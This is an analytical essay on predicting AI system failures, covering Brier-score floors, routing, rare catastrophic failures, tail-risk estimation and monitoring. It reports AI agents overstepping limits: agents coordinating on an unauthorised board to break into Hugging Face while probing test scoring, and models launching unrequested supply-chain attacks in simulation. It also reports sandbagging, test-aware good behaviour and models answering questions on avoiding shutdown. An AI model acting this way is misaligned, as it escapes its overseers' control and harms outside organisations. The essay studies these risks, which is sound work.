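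### The limit on forecasts made before the run

Better predictors will probably appear, but randomness in the system itself limits what they can achieve. Suppose a system succeeds on a task with probability *p* whenever somebody runs it. If the forecast is *f*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

A perfect forecaster sets *f* equal to *p*, which makes the second term zero. The first term doesn't depend on *f*, so better forecasts can't reduce it. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks is therefore the lowest expected Brier score for any forecaster that predicts before the run.

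This floor is directly related to outcome consistency, which is the average of (2*p* − 1)². Since (2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*),

floor = (1 − consistency)/4.

A system with a consistency of 0.6 has a floor of 0.10. If its accuracy is 80%, a predictor that always predicts 80% scores 0.16. Even the best possible forecasts could reduce that by only 0.06, or a little over a third.

The formula implies that the improved predictor in the example can reach its Brier score of 0.029 only if the accurate system's consistency is at least 0.88. If the system instead has a 90% chance of success on every task, its consistency is 0.64 and the lowest possible Brier score is 0.09. Always forecasting 90% already achieves that score, so further research could not improve on it. Before paying for a better predictor, a buyer can check whether the system is consistent enough by running a sample of tasks several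 times.

A small number of runs makes a system look more consistent than it is. In the extreme case of one run per task, every task appears to succeed always or never, so the measured consistency is 1. With *K* independent runs per task and a measured consistency of *m*, the corrected value is

(*Km* − 1)/(*K* − 1).

If five runs give a measured consistency of 0.6, the corrected figure is 0.5, and the floor rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

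How useful forecasts can be depends on which tasks the randomness affects, as well as on consistency. Suppose a system with 90% accuracy and a consistency of 0.81 always fails on 50 of 1,000 tasks and has about a 5% chance of failing on each of the others. A perfect predictor would flag the 50, but the other 950 would still produce 50 failures on average. With referrals at 0.1*C*, the total is 55*C*, well above the predictable system's 36*C*.

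The second system always fails on 5 tasks, has an even chance on 190, and always succeeds on the rest. A perfect predictor would flag all 195 tasks that the system could fail, and referring them would cost 19.5*C* and leave no failures. Randomness does little damage when it is concentrated in a few recognisable tasks, but it makes forecasting almost useless when it is spread thinly over hundreds.

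A predictor that sees the output can have an error below the floor, because the run has already determined whether the output is correct. A programmer who tests a piece of code may learn for certain that it works, even if the model fails on half its attempts at that task. Checking outputs is therefore another way to keep the most accurate system, as long as somebody can check them before they take effect.

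Developers can also lower the floor by removing the randomness. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, *p* is 0 or 1 for every task and the floor is zero, though someone still has to find a pattern in the failures.

### What better predictors require

Proponents of predictable systems can reply that good predictors take work to build and maintain. A company that changes models every few months has to collect new test results for its predictor each time, and until then its forecasts are for a model it no longer runs.

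Researchers have found ways to reduce this work. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) tested each new model on a small set of reference questions. A general assessor, trained on earlier models' results, then predicted how the new model would do on other questions. On familiar kinds of question, this worked about as well as training an assessor on the new model's full results. Once the results and ratings exist, the demand-based predictor from Zhou and colleagues takes four seconds to train on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned language model.

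The cost of making the forecasts matters less than it may seem. In the example, the accurate system with the improved predictor needs 100 fewer referrals per 1,000 tasks than the predictable system. Even if the predictable system's forecasts were free, the accurate system would remain cheaper as long as each of its forecasts cost less than a tenth of a referral, or $5 if a referral costs $50.

A more serious problem is that a predictor can fail at the same time as the system. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each economics problem, and accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. It fell by about 18 points on the problems the models had rated easiest and 6 on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models already failed many of the hardest problems without the passage, so accuracy could not fall on those. Still, a user who relied on the ratings would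 have given the models the problems where accuracy fell most. The models also rated the altered problems slightly easier than the originals, although that result was only marginally significant.

Agents show a similar weakness when they judge their finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), an agent using Google's Gemini predicted that it had succeeded on 77% of its tasks, but the true figure was 22%. Prompting agents to look for faults in their work reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

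An outside predictor avoids some of these shared errors, but it can still fail on unfamiliar tasks, where the system may also be weakest. A dishonest developer could also exploit a public predictor. Zhou and colleagues warn that a developer could use their scales to make a capable model deliberately fail in a believable pattern, so that evaluators underestimate it.

These problems also affect the predictable system if its forecasts come from the same kind of software. The reply supports choosing a weaker system only when its failures follow a rule simple enough to use without a trained predictor. If a car fails only at night, for example, its driver can tell when it might fail, and the rule still works on roads where the car has never been driven. But a software update could change the weakness, so somebody would have to retest the car.

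### Using both systems

A user may be able to use both systems. In the example, suppose the predictable system does its 800 unflagged tasks and the accurate system does the 200 flagged ones. If the accurate system still fails on 10% of those, the first group has 16 failures and the second has 20. The total cost is 36*C*, with no referrals to a person.

This arrangement costs less than sending the flagged tasks to a person when a referral costs more than 0.1*C*, and less than using the accurate system with its improved predictor when a referral costs more than 0.2*C*. The weaker system is still useful because its predictable failures show which tasks to give to the accurate system. But the calculation assumes that tasks that are hard for one system are no harder than usual for the other. If the accurate system failed on half of the flagged tasks, the total would be 116*C*, and using the accurate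 system alone would cost less.

Choosing a model for each task in this way is called routing, and there is some evidence that it works. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used forecasts from its probes to divide mathematics problems among several models. On one dataset, the combination matched the best single model's accuracy and cut the cost of running the models by up to 70%. The quality of the forecasts limited the results more than the rule for choosing models did.

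### When the model has to change

Better forecasts can't make the accurate system usable if its failures are random from run to run, are spread thinly over many tasks, and take effect before anyone can check the output. An example would be an agent that sends payments and has a 5% chance of error on each. The remaining options are to change the system or give the whole job to someone or something else. Changing the system may also be the only practical remedy when failures follow a pattern that nobody can find with the data and time available.

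Such a change doesn't have to lower accuracy. The floor *p*(1 − *p*) falls as *p* moves towards 0 or 1, so making a task succeed more reliably improves both accuracy and predictability. One method is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. If a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a yes-or-no question, the majority of five attempts is right about 84% of the time, and the floor falls from 0.21 to 0.14. If it is right on only 30% of its attempts, the majority is right about 16% of the time, so the floor falls by the same amount but the model fails more often. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy only if the model is already right more often than wrong on enough of the uncertain questions.

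*LLMs Encode Their Failures* compared voting with a single answer generated without random sampling, for three small mathematics and general-purpose models. Voting raised the accuracy of all three by between 2 and 6 percentage points. The AUROC of the forecasts rose from 0.68 to 0.85 for one model, fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for another and barely changed for the third. The single answers involved little randomness, so this comparison doesn't test how much voting helps a system that varies widely from run to run.

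Making failures more predictable requires giving up accuracy when the feature that makes a system more accurate also makes its failures harder to foresee, and nobody can separate the two effects. With only the linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B, a developer would face this choice: reducing the reasoning effort would raise the probe's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.78, but the model's failures would rise from 80 to 134 per 1,000 tasks. The neural network made that loss of accuracy largely unnecessary. Before giving up accuracy, a developer should therefore measure how consistent the system is, try several kinds of predictor, and see whether anyone can check the outputs in time.

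## The objection that ordinary errors say little about rare catastrophes

AUROC, consistency and the other measures discussed so far are all calculated from failures common enough to count. Catastrophic failures, which are so harmful that they account for most of the expected harm even when they are very rare, may never appear in that data. Critics argue that a predictor with an excellent record on everyday mistakes could fail to predict a catastrophic one.

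The objection contains two separate claims. The statistical claim is that catastrophes are too rare in test data for anyone to train or check a predictor of them. The causal claim is that catastrophes arise differently from ordinary mistakes, so a good record on ordinary mistakes doesn't carry over to catastrophes.

Catastrophes can be rare without having different causes from ordinary errors, or have different causes without being rare. Suppose a car often misses pedestrians at night, and one miss in 10,000 kills somebody. The deaths are rare, but they have the same cause as the harmless misses, so a forecast of the misses covers the deaths too. An agent, on the other hand, might attack other people's computers for reasons unrelated to its wrong answers, but often enough for testers to count the attacks.

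### What a one-in-a-million failure adds

In the running example, with referrals at 0.1*C*, the accurate system costs 100*C* per 1,000 tasks and the predictable one 36*C*. A failure that has a one-in-a-million chance on each task and costs 100,000*C* would add 0.1*C* to the expected cost of a task. That is 100*C* per 1,000 tasks, nearly three times the predictable system's ordinary cost.

If both systems carry this risk, both totals rise by 100*C* and the predictable system's total is still lower by 64*C*. The accurate system is the better choice only if the predictable system's catastrophe rate is higher by more than 0.64 in a million. A difference that small would not show up in a trial of a few thousand tasks.

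| Cost of one catastrophe | Difference in rate that reverses the choice | Catastrophe-free tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000*C* | 64 in a million | 47,000 |
| 10,000*C* | 6.4 in a million | 470,000 |
| 100,000*C* | 0.64 in a million | 4.7 million |
| 1,000,000*C* | 0.064 in a million | 47 million |

The last column is for a buyer who wants 95% confidence that the predictable system's rate is below the figure in the middle column. Below that figure, the predictable system remains the better choice even if the accurate one never fails catastrophically.

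The accurate system could also be the one that has more catastrophes, so the objection doesn't favor accuracy. It shows that the difference in catastrophes, which nobody has measured, could outweigh everything that people have measured.

There may be no clear line between ordinary failures and catastrophic ones. Severity is heavy-tailed when a few very harmful failures account for much of the total harm. Suppose every failure does at least *C* units of harm, and the share of failures that do more than *x* times *C* is 1/*x*¹·¹. Half of all failures then do less than 1.9*C*, but the average is 11*C*. Only about one failure in 2,000 does more than 1,000*C*, and these failures account for half of the expected harm. The predictable system has 16 residual failures per 1,000 tasks, so it would run for about 125,000 tasks, on average, before producing one this severe, and until then its record would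 make it look much safer than it is.

As before, high stakes alone don't favour the accurate system. If failures have an average severity of 11*C*, the accurate system's losses are 1,100*C* per 1,000 tasks and the predictable system's are 196*C*. These figures assume that the predictor catches severe failures as reliably as mild ones, which is false if the causal claim is right.

### How much testing it takes

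If each task has a chance *p* of catastrophe and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing at least one catastrophe in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the catastrophe rate is below one in a million needs about 3 million tasks without a catastrophe. For other low rates *p*, the number of tasks is roughly 3/*p*.

Telling two systems apart takes longer. If one has a failure rate of 1 in a million and the other 1.64 in a million, a tester needs to run about 50 million tasks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

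Checking a predictor of catastrophes is harder still, because the catastrophes have to happen first. To show with 95% confidence that a predictor catches at least 90% of them, a tester needs 29 catastrophes, and the predictor must catch every one. If one task in a million ends in catastrophe, that takes about 29 million tasks. The usual scores don't help, since one missed catastrophe in a million tasks can raise the Brier score by at most a millionth. But even a crude predictor would save more than it cost. Per 1,000 tasks, one that flagged 1% of all tasks and caught 90% of the catastrophes would cost 1*C* in referrals and save 90*C*.

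Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

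They also asked whether extrapolation could shorten the testing. Reliability growth models use the record of bugs found and fixed to estimate how often the corrected program will fail. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. So even a perfectly accurate extrapolation might not make the testing feasible.

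In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also examined other kinds of evidence, such as redundant components and good engineering practice. They concluded that all the evidence combined would often fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Later writers credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed one in a 2011 retrospective. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence about it.

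An AI system that handles separate short tasks is much easier to test than a flight computer that makes ten decisions a second. With 10,000 copies of an agent, 3 million one-hour runs would take about 12 days. Littlewood and Strigini raised the harder problem in 2011, which is that as computers make huge numbers of tests practical, the test itself becomes the main source of doubt. If a grader wrongly reports a catastrophe in one run out of 10,000, 3 million runs will produce 300 false alarms to investigate. A grader that overlooks real catastrophes is worse, because finding none would then be no evidence that the system is safe.

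One in a million is also a poor standard for a widely used system. At a billion tasks a day, that rate would lead to 1,000 catastrophes a day. Keeping the expected number to one a year would require a rate of one in 365 billion, and a developer would have to test about 1.1 trillion tasks to demonstrate it.

### Whether catastrophes have causes of their own

The causal claim is easiest to believe for agents. A system often gives a wrong answer because it lacks some ability, but breaking into a company's computers takes considerable ability. A more capable system may therefore make fewer ordinary mistakes and be able to do more damage. And if an agent breaks a rule to finish its task, an evaluation that scores only the result will record a success. A success predictor trained on such records would learn nothing about the rule-breaking, however many examples they contained.

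In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) distinguish four kinds of failure: failures of a component, such as a wrong prediction; failures of the agent's checking and stopping routines; unauthorised conduct; and failures of governance or of groups of agents. An airline chatbot's false information about fares was mainly a failure of the first kind. The 2026 incidents in which agents escaped from security tests involved all four. A forecast of wrong predictions therefore covers only some of these failures.

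An old argument from near misses counters this objection. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If all of these share the same causes, people can learn about rare disasters by studying common mishaps, and can prevent some disasters by preventing the mishaps.

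Critics reply that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. An overfilled tower that did not ignite would have been a better warning of that risk than minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

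The Autopilot crashes described earlier illustrate both sides. All the fatal crashes were frontal collisions, so nonfatal frontal collisions were good warnings of them. Skids were also common, but they were not good warnings of fatal crashes.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the unlit tower might be an attempt to enter a forbidden system that a security barrier stopped. Counting such attempts can reduce the testing needed. If agents make one such attempt per 1,000 tasks, and the barrier fails to stop one attempt in 1,000, the catastrophe rate is one per million tasks, and a tester can estimate each part with thousands of tests instead of millions. But the barrier's failure rate has to be measured on the agents that make attempts, because they may also be the best at getting through. Butler and Finelli make a similar criticism of how engineers calculated the reliability of backup software.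 The engineers multiplied the failure rates of separately written programs as if the programs failed independently, and no feasible experiment could show that they did.

Near-miss reports also tend to omit the total number of tasks. Pan and colleagues note that incident accounts without this number can help people classify causes but can't be used to calculate a rate. Five blocked attempts would be alarming in 1,000 runs but much less so in 10 million. And if a developer trains a model to stop making the attempts that monitors can detect, the number of blocked attempts will fall even if the danger does not.

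### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The best reply to the statistical claim is that testers don't have to wait for a catastrophe if they can measure how close the system comes to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

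Testers start with a set of queries and estimate, for each, the chance that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. The paper calls this the elicitation probability, *p*. It can be above zero for a query that has never produced the behaviour in testing, and it is informative in a way that a simple record of "no failure" isn't. Testers then convert each probability to a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

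which rises as *p* rises and spreads out the very small probabilities.

Next, they take the ten highest scores and work out what share of queries, *S*, exceeds each one. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of many distributions approaches a shape in which log *S* falls in a straight line as the score rises. Testers fit that line,

log *S* = *aψ* + *b*,

and extend it. To forecast the score that one query in *n* will exceed, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for *ψ*, which gives −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Finally, they convert this score back to a probability.

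A straight line means that log *p* shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the line continues, the exponent will be 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.7 for one in 100,000. So if the worst of 1,000 test queries has about a 0.1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 2%.

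Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured each query's chance of producing one specific harmful output, which can be calculated without repeated sampling. Their forecast of the highest such chance was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

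They also forecast how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a threshold that no query in the test set had reached. These forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

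An estimate that is off by a factor of six is good by the standards of this problem. A developer could still use it to detect a catastrophe rate 1,000 times higher than they had assumed. But it isn't accurate enough to choose between the two example systems, because the choice depends on a difference of 0.64 in a million, and a true rate of 1 in a million could easily be estimated as 0.2 or 6 in a million.

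The experiments also stop at deployments 1,000 times larger than the test set, whereas a popular chatbot may answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, though they point out that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model as it improves.

### When use brings a new kind of input

That assumption can fail even if the mix of queries never changes. Suppose one task in a million belongs to a special kind that the system fails half the time. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of containing none of these, so the ten highest scores and the line fitted through them probably describe only the other tasks. Ten million tasks in use would include about ten special ones, and the system would fail about five of them. The forecast would have left out those failures.

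In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with chatbots, to test forecasts of the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The extreme-value forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum also state the causal claim precisely: if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict its scores on the rare ones.

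They respond by changing the model so that its highest risks are easier to forecast, which revives the case for predictable systems in a new form. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Making the model more dangerous could also reduce this error, so they allow only adjustments that lower an input's risk score.

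In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to be safer, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated world with rare traps, the error of a software agent's forecast fell by a factor of 14, and the agent also earned more reward. Both systems became more predictable without giving up their main ability, so these results support changing the model but not sacrificing accuracy. The gain was smaller on the toxic prompts, typically a factor of about three in squared error. There is no guarantee for a kind of input that was also missing from the training set.

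### Estimating the chance of a rare output

A separate line of research tries to measure very low probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why single answers are a poor guide to them, using five models and 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 answers per request. A buyer comparing the two on a standard test could have picked the one more likely to produce a harmful answer over many uses.

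Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples. They altered a copy of the model so that harmful outputs became common, sampled from the copy, and weighted each output by how much less likely it was under the original. If an output has a chance of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered copy, it will appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the copy. Each appearance has a weight of 1/1,000, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original would probably not include the output at all. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one request is of little use in predicting the risk of another.

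Importance sampling can also miss the failures it is meant to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the weights on those outputs become enormous and the estimate can collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Their method still requires someone to define the event beforehand.

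Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a randomly generated input would make a small model produce a particular token. They used over 4 billion samples to establish the true rates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and tested methods for estimating those rates using only about 65,000 runs of the model. Methods that searched for inputs producing the token did best. The next best method needed no such examples. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 samples into 4 billion artificial ones.

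The second approach matters because some dangerous inputs may be practically impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton are particularly concerned about a model that looks for clues that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. However many tests such a model passed, the results would be no evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Their experiments, which involved single tokens and artificial inputs, are far from that case.

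The ranking of these estimators depends on which errors people most want to avoid. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the search methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their new method was less biased, but the recombination method did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. Someone auditing a system for catastrophic risk might sensibly prefer the estimator that tends to overestimate.

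*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance of extreme resource consumption in ten open models and two frontier ones. The results varied widely with the model and the mix of prompts, so an estimate for one system or group of users may not hold for another. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

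### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring worked.

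This fits the causal claim well. A success predictor would have estimated whether each agent would solve its assigned problem. Even if it had forecast every wrong answer, it would not have estimated whether an agent would leave the test environment, and an agent that gained an advantage by leaving might have scored higher.

The number of agents involved also undermines calculations that treat each run as independent. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided for itself, with a one-in-1,000 chance of joining, about one would have taken part. Agents that share a model and exchange messages can fail together, which is one way severity can become heavy-tailed.

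Two earlier signs were more relevant, and neither would have appeared in a table of error rates. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, but Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. The other sign was the unauthorised board in OpenAI's own test, which monitors might have caught as events unfolded.

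The incident is weaker evidence for the statistical claim. Nobody has published the number of comparable tests in which agents stayed within their permitted limits, so the rate of such incidents is unknown. This one could have been a one-in-a-million accident or something that would happen again in the next similar test.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

A recent test suggests that such behaviour need not be rare. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed two OpenAI models in a fully simulated environment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against harmful cyber activity were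 switched off for Astra's test, so these aren't rates for the product customers use.

At those rates, if runs are independent, a tester needs only nine runs, not millions, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack by Astra, and about 46 for Sol. The statistical claim fails here because the testers created the situation in which the behaviour occurs, which might seldom arise in ordinary use. OpenAI likewise caught GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping in internal tests.

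The simulation measures with some precision what agents do in the situation it presents, but a rate for ordinary use also depends on how often agents meet a comparable situation there, which remains unknown. If a completed attack would cost 100,000*C*, a gap between the two models of more than 0.64 in a million would reverse the choice in the running example. The gap would be that large if agents met such a situation, with no other safeguard, more than about once in 360,000 tasks.

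It is also unclear whether attempts or the success rate rose between the two models. To complete an attack, an agent must start one and carry it through. Sol may have tried less often, or it may have tried just as often and made more mistakes. In the second case, Sol's ordinary errors were protecting people, and a developer who removed them would have made the model more accurate and more dangerous. A forecast of fewer ordinary failures would have wrongly suggested a lower risk of a completed attack, because a model less likely to fail at a task would have been more likely to complete the attack.

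### Limiting what a failure can cost

People who can't measure how often a catastrophe happens may still be able to limit its size. Suppose a firm caps an agent's spending and permissions so that no failure can cost more than 1,000*C*. A one-in-a-million failure then adds 1*C* per 1,000 tasks instead of 100*C*. To reverse the choice between the example systems, their catastrophe rates would have to differ by 64 in a million. About 47,000 tasks without a catastrophe would rule that out, and most firms could run that many.

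A cap helps the case for predictable systems, because ordinary failures again make up most of the harm and forecasting them becomes useful again. Pan and colleagues recommend such controls, including narrow permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. The cap itself then needs testing. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each time an agent tries to exceed it, catastrophes will return at a rate that depends on how often agents try. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also working under a limit, since OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated.

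## Whether more accurate systems fail less predictably

Buyers have to choose between accuracy and predictable failures only if the most accurate system isn't also the one whose failures are easiest to predict. They wouldn't face this choice if every gain in accuracy also made the remaining failures easier to foresee, but they would face it again with each new model if those gains made failures harder to foresee.

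### The limit of perfect accuracy

As *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, a system that never fails is perfectly predictable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect. They compare predictability with fairness. A classifier that makes no mistakes can't make more of them about one group than another, but the more accurate of two imperfect classifiers isn't necessarily the fairer one.

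Some researchers don't expect agents to reach perfect accuracy soon, because benchmarks get harder as agents improve. Something similar may happen at work, where people who find that a system handles easy jobs well start giving it harder ones. Its failure rate can then stay the same while its abilities grow.

We also can't infer much from the limit about how predictability changes as accuracy rises. With the Brier score as the penalty, the unpredictability *Q* can't exceed *q*(1 − *q*), the score for always predicting success with probability *q*, the system's accuracy. This ceiling is zero at 0% and 100% accuracy and peaks at 0.25 when accuracy is 50%. A system that goes from failing every task of some kind to succeeding on all of them may therefore become less predictable before it becomes more predictable.

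*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives addition as an example. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody relied on them for arithmetic. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people who had begun to use them as calculators were surprised when one failed to add 3,913 and 92.

### When accuracy looks like predictability

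The same ceiling can make an accurate system look predictable when it isn't. If a predictor gives the system's average accuracy as its forecast for every task, its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.0475 for a system that is 95% accurate and 0.21 for one that is 70% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 for both, which is no better than chance.

This affects how to read the results of Rabanser and colleagues, who use 1 minus the Brier score as their summary measure of predictability. If an agent with such uninformative forecasts went from 70% to 95% accuracy, its predictability score would rise from 0.79 to 0.95. Its overall reliability score, which averages predictability, consistency and robustness, would rise by about 0.05 even if consistency and robustness stayed the same.

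*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* shows the effect in real models with figures for the four versions of GPT-3 in the data-formatting experiment. The fourth column below gives the score of a predictor that always states the model's accuracy, and the last column gives the share of that score that the trained assessor eliminated.

| GPT-3 version | Accuracy | Assessor's Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score | Share eliminated |
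|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 52.4% | 0.144 | 0.249 | 42% |
| Babbage | 58.0% | 0.141 | 0.244 | 42% |
| Curie | 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.234 | 45% |
| Davinci | 68.9% | 0.125 | 0.214 | 42% |

The assessor was no better at telling successes from failures for the largest model than for the smallest. Its Brier score, where lower is better, fell by 13% from the smallest model to the largest, but the constant forecast's score fell by 14%. The models' own confidence improved slightly by this standard, from 51% to 55%. These figures are rough because the accuracies are averages over prompts with different numbers of worked examples.

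AUROC doesn't depend on the overall failure rate, but it becomes hard to estimate as failures become rare. With 13 failures and 117 successes, an AUROC of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so it is easy to miss a real difference between two highly accurate systems.

### Two agents in a simulated arena

Proponents compare two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, to show that a weaker agent may be preferable. The comparison comes from *Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues. They studied 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics, in which an agent had to reach a reward in an open arena. For each task they recorded the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of or behind the agent. They also recorded two features that shouldn't matter, the reward's colour and whether it was on the left or the right.

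Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and worse otherwise. Sparklemotion's results showed no clear pattern by reward size or distance. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru might be the better agent to deploy, but they say the two have "similar success rates". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* later called Sparklemotion more accurate and Juohmaru weaker. As Burnell and colleagues presented it, the example shows that similarly accurate agents can differ in predictability, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show that the more accurate agent is less predictable.

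Sparklemotion was also less random than it seemed. It was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left and poor at reaching those on its right. A predictor that used only the features that ought to matter would miss this pattern, but adding the reward's side would capture some of it. The best agents weren't erratic either. Ironbar, one of the highest scorers, succeeded across a wide range of sizes and distances.

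Forecasts across all the agents again show how much accuracy can contribute to predictability. Predicting the overall success rate for every agent and task gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered this to 0.176, and adding the features of the task lowered it only to 0.148. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from knowing which agent was attempting the task.

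### Larger models and easy questions

Zhou and colleagues asked whether models had become more reliable for their users. They tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from an open research project. Some were "raw" models that had only learned to continue text. Developers had trained the others further, to follow instructions or to give answers that people preferred.

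The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about the largest city near a given place, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers phrased each task in 15 ways and scored its difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for instance, scored 35.

Larger and further-trained models answered more questions correctly. They also did worse as questions got harder, so a person's sense of difficulty helped predict how well they would do. But they still got easy questions wrong. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions in any of the five areas, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.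 Overall, the further-trained models matched human expectations of difficulty less closely than the raw models did.

The study also counted how often models avoided answering. Raw models often did, mostly by producing text that wasn't an answer. Further training nearly eliminated avoidance in GPT-4, but many of the questions that had been avoided now got wrong answers that sounded plausible. Avoidance seldom rose with difficulty, so it wasn't a warning that a question was too hard for the model. Losing it still hurt users, because irrelevant text is an obvious failure, while users have to check a confident answer to find out that it's wrong.

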